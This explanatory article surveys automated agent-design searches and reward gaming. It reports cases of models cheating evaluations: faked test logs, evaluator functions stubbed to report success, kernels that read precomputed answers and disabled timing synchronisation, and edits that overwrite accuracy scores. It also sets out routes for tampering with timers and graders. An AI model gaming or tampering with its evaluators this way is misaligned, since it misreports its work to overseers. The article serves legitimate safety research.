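# Expressive search spaces and reward gaming in automated agent design

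## What does an automated search over agent designs change, and what counts as an exploit?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act: the prompts it receives, the tools it can call, the memory it keeps between steps, and the control code that determines when it plans, acts or stops. Engineers call this software the agent harness. For years they improved harnesses by hand, reading failed runs and fixing whatever seemed to have gone wrong. In automated agent design, a program does this work by searching for better agents, usually by rewriting the harness while the model stays fixed.

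The harness affects an agent's performance enough to make an automated search worthwhile. In a small experiment in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), one model fixed 2 of 40 software bugs in a bare harness and 16 of 40 in one that an automated search had rewritten.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) splits an automated search over agent designs into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space is the set of all designs the search can produce. The algorithm picks which to try. The evaluation function gives each design a score, and the code, tests and data that compute this score make up the evaluator. A search that can change only prompts will never produce an agent with a different workflow, because no such agent is in its space. A space is expressive if it contains many different kinds of behaviour,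 like the set of all Python programs but unlike the set of all settings of ten parameters.

### One round of the search

Suppose an agent must make a sorting program faster. The program repeatedly splits a long list into smaller pieces. Once a piece has fewer than 16 items, the program switches to insertion sort, a simple method that is fast on short lists but slow on long ones. A second file, the timer, runs the program on 50 test lists, checks that each one comes back in order, and prints the number of lists sorted per second.

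Each round begins with the choice of an earlier design, called the parent, to build on. A language model reads the parent's code and the record of its performance, then proposes an edit, such as raising the cutoff from 16 to 24. The search runs the edited program on the test lists. The timer shows 104 lists per second, up from the parent's 100, so the search keeps the new version, which may become a parent later. If the timer had shown 97, the search would have discarded the edit and tried another. *autoresearch* (Andrej Karpathy, 2026) applies the same cycle to training a small language model. An agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats this all night.

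Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, write the common form of the loop as

$$H_{t+1} = \arg\max_{H' \in \mathcal{H}_t \cup \{H_t\}} \hat{S}(H')$$

Here $H_t$ is the harness at round $t$, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the batch of candidates proposed by the language model, and $\hat{S}$ is the average score over the search's own tasks, with several attempts at each. The search compares the current harness with these candidates, so an edit that lowers the measured score is never adopted. The formula does not account for how a candidate got its score.

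Real systems differ mostly in which designs they keep. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) describes SkillOpt, which accepts an edit only if the edited version scores higher than the best so far on a separate set of tasks. Hu and colleagues' method adds each new agent to an archive of earlier designs that later rounds can draw on, so a mediocre design can still become a useful ancestor. A design's lineage is the chain of ancestors behind it.

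The sorting example is a simplification because, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out, making a program faster changes the product of an agent's work but not the agent itself. An agent has changed only if something it retains, such as a tool or a rule in its control code, shapes later tasks. The loop is the same in both cases, but a trick in an agent's harness carries over to its later tasks, unlike a trick in a sorting program.

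### What the search may edit

Designers can open up more or less of the system to the search. The options form a rough ladder, from narrow to wide:

1. Prompt text. *GEPA* (2025) evolves only a system's prompts and leaves the model's weights alone.
2. Choices among fixed modules. *AgentSquare* (2024) assembles an agent from modules for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory, and searches over the combinations.
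3. One function of free code. In Hu and colleagues' method, a language model writes a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer, on top of a small fixed framework.
4. The agent's whole codebase. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites its own code.
5. The search procedure itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes edits into one program, so an edit can change how later edits come about.
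6. The evaluator and the computer it runs on. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, illustrate this with a change to two lines, buried among harmless edits, that overwrites an agent's accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it to disk.

Even very open systems usually don't let the search change the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed, and in their main experiments the search also couldn't change the rule for choosing parents. When a search can change the evaluator, the reason is often convenience. Shah and Kathrotia note that a container is simpler to set up with the grading scripts in the agent's own workspace, where the agent can write to them. An agent can sometimes change a time limit too, as the AI Scientist, an automated research pipeline, could.

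An edit's position on the ladder is a poor guide to its size. Replacing the whole sorting algorithm might take 200 lines, while breaking the timer takes one. Zhou and colleagues order agent updates by depth, from the agent's resources to its control structure to the model's weights. They make the same observation about control rules, where a small edit can alter many later decisions, so the scope of a change is more informative than its length.

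The ladder also describes what a search is permitted to write, but the resulting program can affect much more than that. Hu and colleagues observe that a general programming language can in theory express any agent. For the same reason, a function meant only to answer questions can open files, start other programs and inspect the memory of its own process. If nothing blocks it, a search permitted to write one function can produce a function that rewrites the timer.

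### Scores, plateaus and exploits

The intended objective is what the designers want the system to do well. In the example, they want a program that quickly sorts whatever lists its users have. No computer can measure that directly, so the search maximises a proxy score, a number that stands in for the intended objective. Here the proxy score is the number of lists sorted per second on 50 particular lists, as measured by one particular timer. Goodhart's law is the general warning that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

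Early on, the gap between the two hardly matters. The search tries cutoffs of 24, 32 and 28, and the program really does get a little faster. Then every nearby cutoff scores the same or worse. The search has reached a plateau, a region of the search space where the available small changes no longer raise the score. Because evaluations are noisy, Xia and colleagues first score the unchanged harness several times to measure how much its score varies by chance. They treat a search as stalled when its progress over a set number of recent rounds stays within that variation.

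Whether a search has reached a plateau depends on which changes it can make. If it can adjust only the cutoff, it can't improve the sorting program any further. If it can rewrite the algorithm, it can switch to a method that never compares items, such as radix sort, which groups whole numbers digit by digit and can be much faster on long lists of them. If it can edit the timer, it can also leave the plateau by dividing every measured duration by a thousand.

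That last edit is an exploit, meaning a design that raises the proxy score without a matching gain in the intended objective. Reward gaming is producing or selecting an exploit. Neither requires intent, since an edit that breaks the clock by accident still wins its round. When language models propose the edits, however, ignorance is often a poor explanation for an exploit. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from METR, which tests AI models, describes asking OpenAI's model o3 whether a plan to cheat that it had just produced adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten.

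### The exploit surface

The computer security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Similarly, the exploit surface of a search is all the routes by which it can produce an exploit, given what it can read, write and run.

In the sorting example, read access to the test lists is enough to build a program that recognises each list and returns a stored answer. Write access to the timer allows the crude fix described above. The ability to run code is easier to overlook. If the sorting program and the timer share a process, the program can replace the clock function in memory without editing the timer's file. It could also sort the lists while it loads, before the clock starts.

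METR's report describes real examples of each of these. METR asked o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, and the evaluator compared the result with a known correct answer. The submitted code searched back through the running program, found the answer the evaluator had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation step that the timing relied on, so the work seemed to take almost no time. On a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the evaluator's function with a stub that always reported success. These were individual attempts by one model, with no population of designs and no selection over many rounds, so they show that such exploits are possible but not how often a search would find them.

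METR also found this behaviour more than 43 times as common on one set of tasks, RE-Bench, as on another, HCAST. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, but METR notes that the gap could also come from harder tasks or from the different harness the models ran in. The comparison is consistent with the idea that reading the evaluator helps a model to game it, but doesn't show how much it helps.

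### Tampering, unintended solutions and overfitting

A high score can mislead in several ways that call for different remedies. *Tampering* alters the evaluator, its inputs or its records. Wang and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any harness change that raises measured performance without a corresponding gain in capability, but their list of where such changes occur is also useful for the narrower meaning. An edit can interfere with how a design runs, how the evaluator scores it, how the search selects among designs, what the search records, or what it passes on to later rounds. A falsified timing could enter the sorting search at any of these points, so guarding only the timer would leave most of them unprotected.

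An exploit can also satisfy the evaluator in an unintended way without changing it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward gaming in programming tasks, lets agents do this or tamper with the evaluator. An agent can hard-code the expected outputs or submit a program that reads them from the file of test cases, and in both cases the tests run as written. It can also tamper by editing the testing files so that the tests pass automatically. Making those files read-only prevents the edits but not the hard-coding.

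Ordinary overfitting is harder to distinguish from an exploit. Suppose a cutoff of 27 beats 28 on these 50 lists by luck, and the search keeps it. The proxy score has risen and the intended objective has not, which literally meets the definition of an exploit. But the mechanism is different. The program with a cutoff of 27 still sorts by a general method, and its score is only slightly inflated, whereas the program with stored answers gets its score without sorting.

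These categories overlap in practice, and the literature does not separate them consistently. Shah and Kathrotia treat benchmark cheating and overfitting as one failure and evaluator tampering as another. Xia and colleagues count three things as overfitting: favouring candidates that got lucky, accumulating complexity, and writing benchmark-specific patterns into the harness. The last of these can gradually become hard-coding. For example, a rule such as "these lists tend to be nearly sorted already" might be a sensible heuristic or a partial answer key, depending on where the users' lists come from.

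Held-out tests are kept out of the search and used only to check its result. They expose both a lucky cutoff and a table of stored answers, because both lose their advantage on new lists. They expose tampering only if they run under a timer that the design could not alter.

| Edit to the sorting example | Score from the timer | Speed on users' lists | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cutoff from 16 to 24 | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Improvement |
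| Replace the algorithm with a faster one | Much higher | Much higher | Improvement |
| Keep a cutoff that won by luck | Slightly higher | No change | Overfitting |
| Return stored answers for the 50 test lists | Enormous | No gain | Exploit, evaluator unaltered |
| Divide every measured duration by 1,000 | Enormous | No change | Exploit by tampering |

If the search can adjust only the cutoff, it can find a small improvement or a lucky fluke, but no cutoff will make the timer report a false time. If it can write free code, it can find a better algorithm, but the same freedom lets it write a program that returns stored answers. Permission to edit the timer seems different, because no change to a clock makes a list sort faster, although repairing a noisy clock might help the search recognise real gains. This case is awkward for the common claim that each step up the ladder adds real improvements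 and exploits together, and that claim is only a hypothesis to test.

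## Why widen the search space, and does it help a search escape a plateau?

A search over agent designs can stall even when its space contains a better design, because no single edit available to it raises the score. It can also stall because the better design isn't in the space. For example, a search that only adjusts a sorting program's cutoffs can't find radix sort. The score stops rising in both cases, so a plateau alone doesn't reveal the cause. Only a wider space can help if the better design is missing, but a better search procedure might work just as well if the design is present and the search can't reach it.

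### How an extra dimension opens a path

Suppose a search can change one setting, $x$, by one step at a time, and keeps only edits that raise the score. Now give it another setting, $y$, which is either off or on. The scores are:

| | $x = 0$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ off | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| $y$ on | 105 | 110 | 115 |

A search that starts at $x = 0$ with $y$ fixed off is stuck, because its only move drops the score to 90. If the search can also change $y$, it can turn $y$ on (105), raise $x$ twice (110, then 115) and turn $y$ off again (120), gaining at every step. The final design was already in the original space, and the search needed the extra setting only to reach it. The theoretical biologist Michael Conrad called this an extradimensional bypass. He was describing evolution, where a peak in a few dimensions often stops being a peak once there are more directions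 to move in.

A rough calculation shows why. Call two designs neighbours if one edit separates them, and suppose that every design's score is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. A design with $k$ neighbours is then a dead end with probability

$$P(\text{no neighbour scores higher}) = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

because each of the $k+1$ designs is equally likely to be the best. With 2 neighbours, a third of all designs are dead ends. With 99, it's one in a hundred. Real scores aren't independent, since similar programs tend to score similarly, so the numbers are only an illustration. There is also a catch. A search has to test neighbours to find the good one, and an escape route that takes ten thousand evaluations to find is not much use to a search that runs eighty.

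Edits that leave the score unchanged can also help a search reach new designs. Suppose an edit moves the sorting program's comparison rule into a separate function. The program runs no faster, but a later edit can now replace the rule by changing one line instead of code in six places. Biologists call such changes neutral, and a population can drift far from where it started by accumulating them. Whether a search can drift this way depends on its rule for accepting edits as well as its search space. SkillOpt discards neutral edits because it accepts only those that beat the best score so far. A search that archives every working design keeps them, along with designs that score somewhat worse.

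"Neighbour" is harder to define when a language model proposes the changes. Classical evolutionary search makes small, random changes, but a language model can rewrite a whole function in one edit and cross the valley if it proposes the right rewrite. Where a search that uses a language model gets stuck therefore depends partly on what the model tends to propose.

### Searching over programs

Most early methods for automating agent design edited only prompts. Hu and colleagues argued for searching over code instead, partly because code can express any agent. Language models also write Python well already, so they can propose more sensible edits in it than in a custom notation for graphs of model calls. A search over code can build on existing agent frameworks, and people can read what it produces. The models' skill with Python matters most here because it keeps their proposals far from random,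 which answers the worry that the enormous space of all programs is too large to search.

The main case study used small grid puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. GPT-4 wrote new agents over 25 iterations, and GPT-3.5 powered them. The best agent used a complex feedback mechanism that combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well at first. On other benchmarks, the discovered agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100 in reading comprehension and by 14.4% in maths. These comparisons did not include the same search confined to prompts, so they show that searching over code works but not how much the wider space contributed. An important early discovery was also to generate several answers, refine them and combine the best, which takes extra model calls on every question.

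*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the search edit much more of the agent. The search started from one simple coding agent with tools for running shell commands and for viewing and editing whole files. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive, usually favouring high scorers. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, the solve rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7% over the full benchmark, most of which the search had never used.

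The edits were sensible engineering changes that let the agent view files by line range and replace individual strings instead of entire files. The agent also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. Sakana AI's own account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, lists the same kinds of features and reports that the system sometimes faked test logs.

Twice in the winning agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, an agent scored below its parent before the lineage overtook every earlier design. A search that kept only improvements would have abandoned this lineage. The search could escape the local optimum because its archive kept lower-scoring agents, and an archive can be used with a search space of any width.

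The project's ablations, which rerun a system with one part removed, support the same conclusion. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to the agent never made it better at writing further improvements. Scores rose early and then tapered off. The other had no archive, and each new agent built on the latest working one, so a bad edit handicapped every later agent. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks. But all three could edit the same agent code, so the ablations compare search procedures in a wide space and don't test how a search in a narrower one would have done.

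The gains also depended on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the SWE-bench search had not used, the evolved agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini helped other models much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Much of the Polyglot gain may therefore have come from compensating for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

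Changing how parents are chosen can improve results even when the search space stays the same. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) also let coding agents rewrite their own code, but judged a parent by how well its descendants had done instead of by its own score. This method found a better agent on SWE-bench Verified than earlier self-improving systems did, with 2.38 times less processor time. So at least some of the apparent limits of a search space come from the search procedure.

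### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn failures into instructions for the next edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made that procedure editable too. They argue that skill at coding helps an agent rewrite its own code, but skill at other tasks, such as reviewing papers, does not. Outside coding, better task performance may not lead to better edits, so the procedure that writes the edits has to improve separately.

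On Polyglot this extra freedom made little difference. The score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The interesting results came from predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and from designing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. Each figure is the median of five runs on held-out tests:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
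|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable improvement procedure | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Same system, fixed procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Same system, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The comparison between the editable and fixed procedures is fairly informative about expressiveness, because both versions keep an archive and run for the same 100 iterations. However, the starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the right format. More importantly, the full system, which could edit its own improvement procedure, did about as well as the version with a good fixed procedure written by a person, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. That is useful if nobody wants to write a procedure for every domain, but it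 doesn't show that the search needed the wider space.

In the robot task, the search produced an agent that was better at getting a robot's training past a local optimum, but this doesn't show that the search over agents escaped a plateau. The held-out test asked for a reward function that would get the robot's torso as high as possible. A robot can easily get stuck at standing tall, which is a local optimum in its training. Agents from the full system almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, while those from the hand-customised system often failed to.

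### Changing what the harness can do

In *Harness Evolution as Learning*, Gan, Gong and Liu (2026) tested whether there is some behaviour that text alone cannot produce. They gave an assistant everyday tasks in simulated apps, along with a user's preferences, and measured how often it violated each preference. They kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the harness.

For simple preferences, text was enough. Stating the required format for payment notes cut violations from 1.00, meaning every time, to 0.07. Stating that text messages must end with the user's first name cut them from 1.00 to 0.00. The results were much worse for preferences that needed a calculation or knowledge of past behaviour:

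| Preference | Stated in text | Harness checks and rejects | Harness computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a checksum based on the message's character count | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Pay with the user's habitual card | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Keep a running total of payments to a recipient | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The checking harness rejects a wrong answer and makes the model try again without ever supplying the right one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts. The computing harness can compute the value itself or overwrite the relevant part of the model's action.

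Gan and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem. They assume that added text only changes how likely a fixed model is to show behaviours it already has. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{text}}$ be the set of policies, or ways of acting, that text can produce, let $R(\pi)$ be the expected loss of a policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that suits the user best. The smallest shortfall that any text can achieve is then

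$$\Delta = \inf_{\pi \in \mathcal{R}_{\text{text}}} R(\pi) - R(\pi^*)$$

If $\Delta$ is greater than zero, searching over prompts cannot close the gap, but a harness that transforms the model's actions may be able to. The paper calls this shortfall the approximation error, which is one part of a longer decomposition. The theorem depends on its assumption, which might not hold for a prompt that gets a model to count characters one by one.

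This experiment shows that a narrow search space can lack the right design and that the wider space contains good ones. No archive or change of model confounds the result. However, Gan and colleagues designed the computing harnesses for these particular preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that an automated search would find them.

### Varying the search space itself

Experiments that vary what a search may edit are rarer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so an agent must work out the rules by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs relative to a human. All versions started from the same harness and had 2,000 actions. One could edit nothing, another could edit only its memory, and the widest could also write skills,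 tools and hooks (code that runs automatically at set moments).

| What the agent could edit | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools, for example to compare successive frames of a game. In one game GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with a fixed harness, 1.5 with editable memory and 100 with everything editable. But Claude Opus 4.8 did worse with everything editable than with only memory editable in 6 of the 25 games. The model, games, starting point and action budget were the same across conditions, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of expressiveness. However, the budget counted only moves in the game, so the widest version may also have used more computation between moves. Each harness was also fitted to a single game, so these scores don't show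 whether its tools would be useful elsewhere.

Shah and Kathrotia made a similar comparison with coding agents. Their starting harness fixed 2 of 40 bugs. A search that edited one code module at a time, and kept only edits that passed validation, produced a harness that fixed 16. A search that could write only text rules produced one that fixed 1. Its first rule was not to finish with an empty or untested patch, but nothing enforced this. In a repository that the search had never seen, the share of runs that ended without verification rose from 15% to 30%. A search that could rewrite all four modules at once, with no validation, produced a harness that fixed 17 bugs.

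The token counts help separate better design from extra computation. The unrestricted rewrite raised the turn limit from 12 to 28 and used 451,600 tokens per task, so much of its gain may have come from extra computation. The module-by-module harness kept the limit at 12 and used 46,700 tokens per task, well under half of what the starting harness used. Even with three attempts per task, the starting harness produced only 2 fixes. Extra computation at run time therefore can't explain the modular result, although that search used 100 trial runs and the others used 24 each. The large jump came from access to code. Removing the remaining restrictions added almost nothing, since the difference between 16 and 17 fixes is negligible with only 40 tasks.

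### When a narrower space does better

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated search that did well partly by ruling designs out. It treats an agent as a set of model calls connected by code. The search could edit the prompts and the connecting code, but not the choice of model, the randomness of its output or the output format. It also had ready-made operators, such as one that reviews and revises an answer. Across six benchmarks, AFlow beat earlier automated methods by 19.5%.

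They attribute the weakness of Hu and colleagues' method to its search algorithm, not its large space. That method stores earlier agents in a simple list. AFlow keeps a tree of workflows, with a record of which edits to each one helped or failed, and picks workflow $i$ as the next parent with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

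where $n$ is the number of candidates, $s_i$ is the score of workflow $i$, $s_{\max}$ is the best score, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The first term gives every candidate some chance however badly it scores. The candidates always include the initial blank workflow, so the search can leave a local optimum by starting over.

AFlow changed the space and the algorithm together, so the 19.5% can't be attributed entirely to either. Its space also isn't very narrow, since the connecting code can contain loops and conditions. Still, the result is evidence against treating more freedom as the obvious remedy when a search over code performs poorly. Better building blocks and a better memory of past attempts may help more.

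### Extra attempts and task-specific fitting

The most serious objection to the reported gains is that a search gets many tries at a benchmark, which raises its score even if the harness never improves. Wang and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three models and a budget of five rounds or attempts per task. Without access to the tests, one attempt with the starting harness solved 68.2% of tasks on average. Making five independent attempts and letting the model choose among them solved 72.3%. A harness evolved over five rounds solved 67.4%, slightly less than one attempt with the starting harness.

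With access to the tests, evolved harnesses succeeded on 69.7% of single attempts, compared with 67.6% for the original harness. When success in any of the five rounds counted, harness evolution reached 79.0%, but repeatedly refining the solution with the original harness reached 87.1%. Wang and colleagues then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks and tested them on 34 others, where the average was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

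This matters for the Darwin Gödel Machine because one feature it discovered was making several attempts and choosing the best. Its baselines did not include the starting agent with the same number of retries, so some of the rise from 20% to 50% might have been possible without searching over code, though how much is unclear. The Terminal-Bench result also doesn't show that the longer search was wasted, because five rounds with a single evolution method is a much shorter search than 80 rounds with an archive.

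The same team's success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a wider search space is worth having when a better harness can help a lot. On Terminal-Bench, a shell and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks a model can solve, so a better harness can add little. The ARC-AGI-3 games leave far more room for improvement, and purpose-built tools can provide some of that improvement.

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, found gains on held-out tasks. Models started from a 49-line harness and could rewrite any of it, with a cap on new lines per round. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points on average, enough to match harnesses built by engineers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. Its score on one benchmark outside the search rose from 34 to 90, mainly because the new harness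 shortened command outputs that had overflowed the model's input limit. These improvements partly reflect how minimal the starting harness was.

The same freedom hurt a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Luna's final harness scored 9.23 points below its starting one, after the model added code that shortened the conversation history and deleted users' requests along with it. When runs then ran long, the model misdiagnosed the cause and cut the history further. Xu also observed that all four models made similar kinds of edits. The instructions mentioned skills, memory and subagents as possible additions, but none of the evolved harnesses contained any of them. These searches could in principle have produced almost any program, but they explored only a small part of that space.

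Some searches stall even when the search space contains a good design. In another experiment, Gan and colleagues wrote out five preferences in full, and the assistant violated them at a rate of only 0.071. Two methods that edit stored text should in principle have been able to find something similar. They cut the violation rate from 0.881 to between 0.4 and 0.5 after six interactions, then stopped improving and finished near 0.48 after 24. A method that could also learn runtime checks finished near 0.57. The searches stalled partly because the feedback left out details of two preferences, such as the exact format for the user's initials, which more freedom to edit the harness would not have supplied.

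## Why should a wider space contain more exploits as well as more improvements?

When designers widen a search space without removing anything from it, every design the search could already produce is still available, along with some new ones. Let $A$ be the narrower space and $B$ the wider one. Let $P(d)$ be the proxy score of a design $d$, and let $V(d)$ be its true value, meaning how well it serves the intended objective. Since $B$ contains everything in $A$,

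$$\max_{d \in B} P(d) \ge \max_{d \in A} P(d) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{d \in B} V(d) \ge \max_{d \in A} V(d)$$

Widening the search space can only raise the best attainable proxy score and the best attainable true value, or leave them unchanged. But the search maximises the proxy score $P$, so at best it finds the design with the highest $P$, and a wider space can change which design that is to one with a lower true value.

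Here are some invented numbers for the sorting program, in lists sorted per second:

| Design | Narrowest space that contains it | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 24 | Cutoffs only | 104 | 103 |
| Radix sort | Free code | 300 | 290 |
| Stored answers for the test lists, ordinary sorting for the rest | Free code | 5,000 | 100 |

Widening a search space can make the outcome worse, but it doesn't have to. A perfect search over cutoffs returns a program worth 103, while a perfect search over free code returns the stored answers, worth 100, even though that space also contains radix sort, worth 290. If free code had added only radix sort, the wider search would have done far better than the narrow one.

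If the evaluator stays the same, the wider space contains every exploit in the narrower one, so it has at least as many. The same reasoning doesn't show that it has more, and exploits might make up a smaller share of the wider space.

One reason to expect more exploits in a wider space is that evaluators ignore many differences between programs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evaluation as a kind of compression, in which many different behaviours receive the same score. A flawed evaluator might give a valid proof and a fabricated one equal marks. Programs that differ only in their cutoff all sort the lists, so little important information is lost when the timer reduces each one to a single number. Programs in free code can also differ in whether they sort at all, when they do the work and which clock they read, but the timer still produces only one number. The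 more kinds of behaviour a space contains, the more ways a bad program can get a good score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that compression alone doesn't prove that gaming must occur.

A narrow space can be unsafe too. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents whose whole behaviour is one number, the probability of choosing one action over another. A search space can hardly be less expressive than that. When the evaluator has the wrong target, producing more variants per generation only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving.

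### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent collects rewards by acting in an environment. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the intended reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

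$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

That is, $\pi$ scores higher on the proxy although $\pi'$ is better under the true reward. The proxy is unhackable on the set if no pair of policies in it satisfies both inequalities.

A proxy that is hackable on one set is hackable on every larger set, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are in $\Pi$ and satisfy both inequalities, and suppose a larger set contains all of $\Pi$.
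2. Then $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are also in the larger set and still satisfy both inequalities, so the proxy is hackable there too.

A proxy that is unhackable over a small set of policies can become hackable when the set grows, as a variation on one of Skalse and colleagues' examples shows. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but the proxy counts only the attic. If the robot has time for just one room, the proxy is unhackable, because it ranks the attic above rooms that are just as good and never ranks a worse choice above a better one. If the robot can clean any combination of rooms, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring a room doesn't always make a proxy hackable, though. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable even when the robot can clean any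 combination.

Hackability doesn't quite match the idea of an exploit. It treats both kinds of disagreement alike, so a proxy counts as hackable even if its only problem is that it gives a low score to an excellent policy, which a search would then miss. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the definition arguably too strict. The definition is also too lenient in one respect, because it allows the proxy score to rise while the true value stays the same. For example, storing answers in the sorting program is an exploit even if the program runs no faster or slower for its users, but comparing this version with the original doesn't make the timer hackable.

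### Large sets, finite sets and programs

A proxy that gives every policy the same value is unhackable, but it can't guide a search. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy trivial, and they call two reward functions equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A designer would like a proxy between these two cases, one that is simpler than the intended objective but never contradicts it.

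Their main theorem shows that if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on it are equivalent. A set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with nearly the same action probabilities. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions rank policies differently, then one rises while the other falls in some direction, and an open set always has room for a small step in that direction. The theorem still applies when only near-optimal policies or only almost deterministic policies are considered, since those sets also contain open sets. A non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the intended objective therefore requires a set of policies that contains no open set.

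Results are more favorable for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues stated that if at least two policies in such a set behave differently, any intended reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) corrected this statement, because the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not lie on a single line. The simplest counterexample is a set of two policies. A proxy can only rank them in the right order, which makes it equivalent, rank them in the wrong order, which makes it hackable, or tie them, which makes it trivial. The correction is minor, and three policies whose visit counts form a triangle are enough to restore the result.

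A search over programs with a maximum length covers only finitely many policies, because each program, run with a fixed language model, produces one policy, which may involve chance. These policies are isolated points, so they contain no open set, and the impossibility theorem doesn't directly apply.

The finite result guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but designers choose an evaluator using the tests they have, without checking every program in the space. The guarantee also applies to one set at a time, so a proxy that is unhackable on a narrow space may become hackable when the space grows. And a finite set can be so dense that the gaps between its policies hardly matter. If two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, they also rank close enough approximations of those policies in opposite orders. Programs that can call a random number generator can approximate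 a wide variety of policies, so a large space of programs may well contain such approximations.

### Whether a gate can admit only improvements

Designers could keep the space wide and check every proposed edit, accepting only real improvements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether an automated gate could do this perfectly. They treated agents as programs and required the gate to decide on every proposal. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

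They proved that no gate can accept every improvement and reject every other program. Suppose such a gate exists and the current agent outputs 0 on a task where the right answer is 1. Now consider a program that first runs the gate on its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible. If the gate accepts the program, the program outputs 0 and is no better than the current agent. If the gate rejects it, the program outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Adding randomness doesn't help, since the result holds even for a gate that may err up to a third of the time on each proposal.

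The argument depends on expressiveness because it applies only if the search space contains programs that can run the gate. A space of free code may contain many such programs, while a list of cutoffs contains none. But such a contrived program could cause trouble only if the search proposed it, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is.

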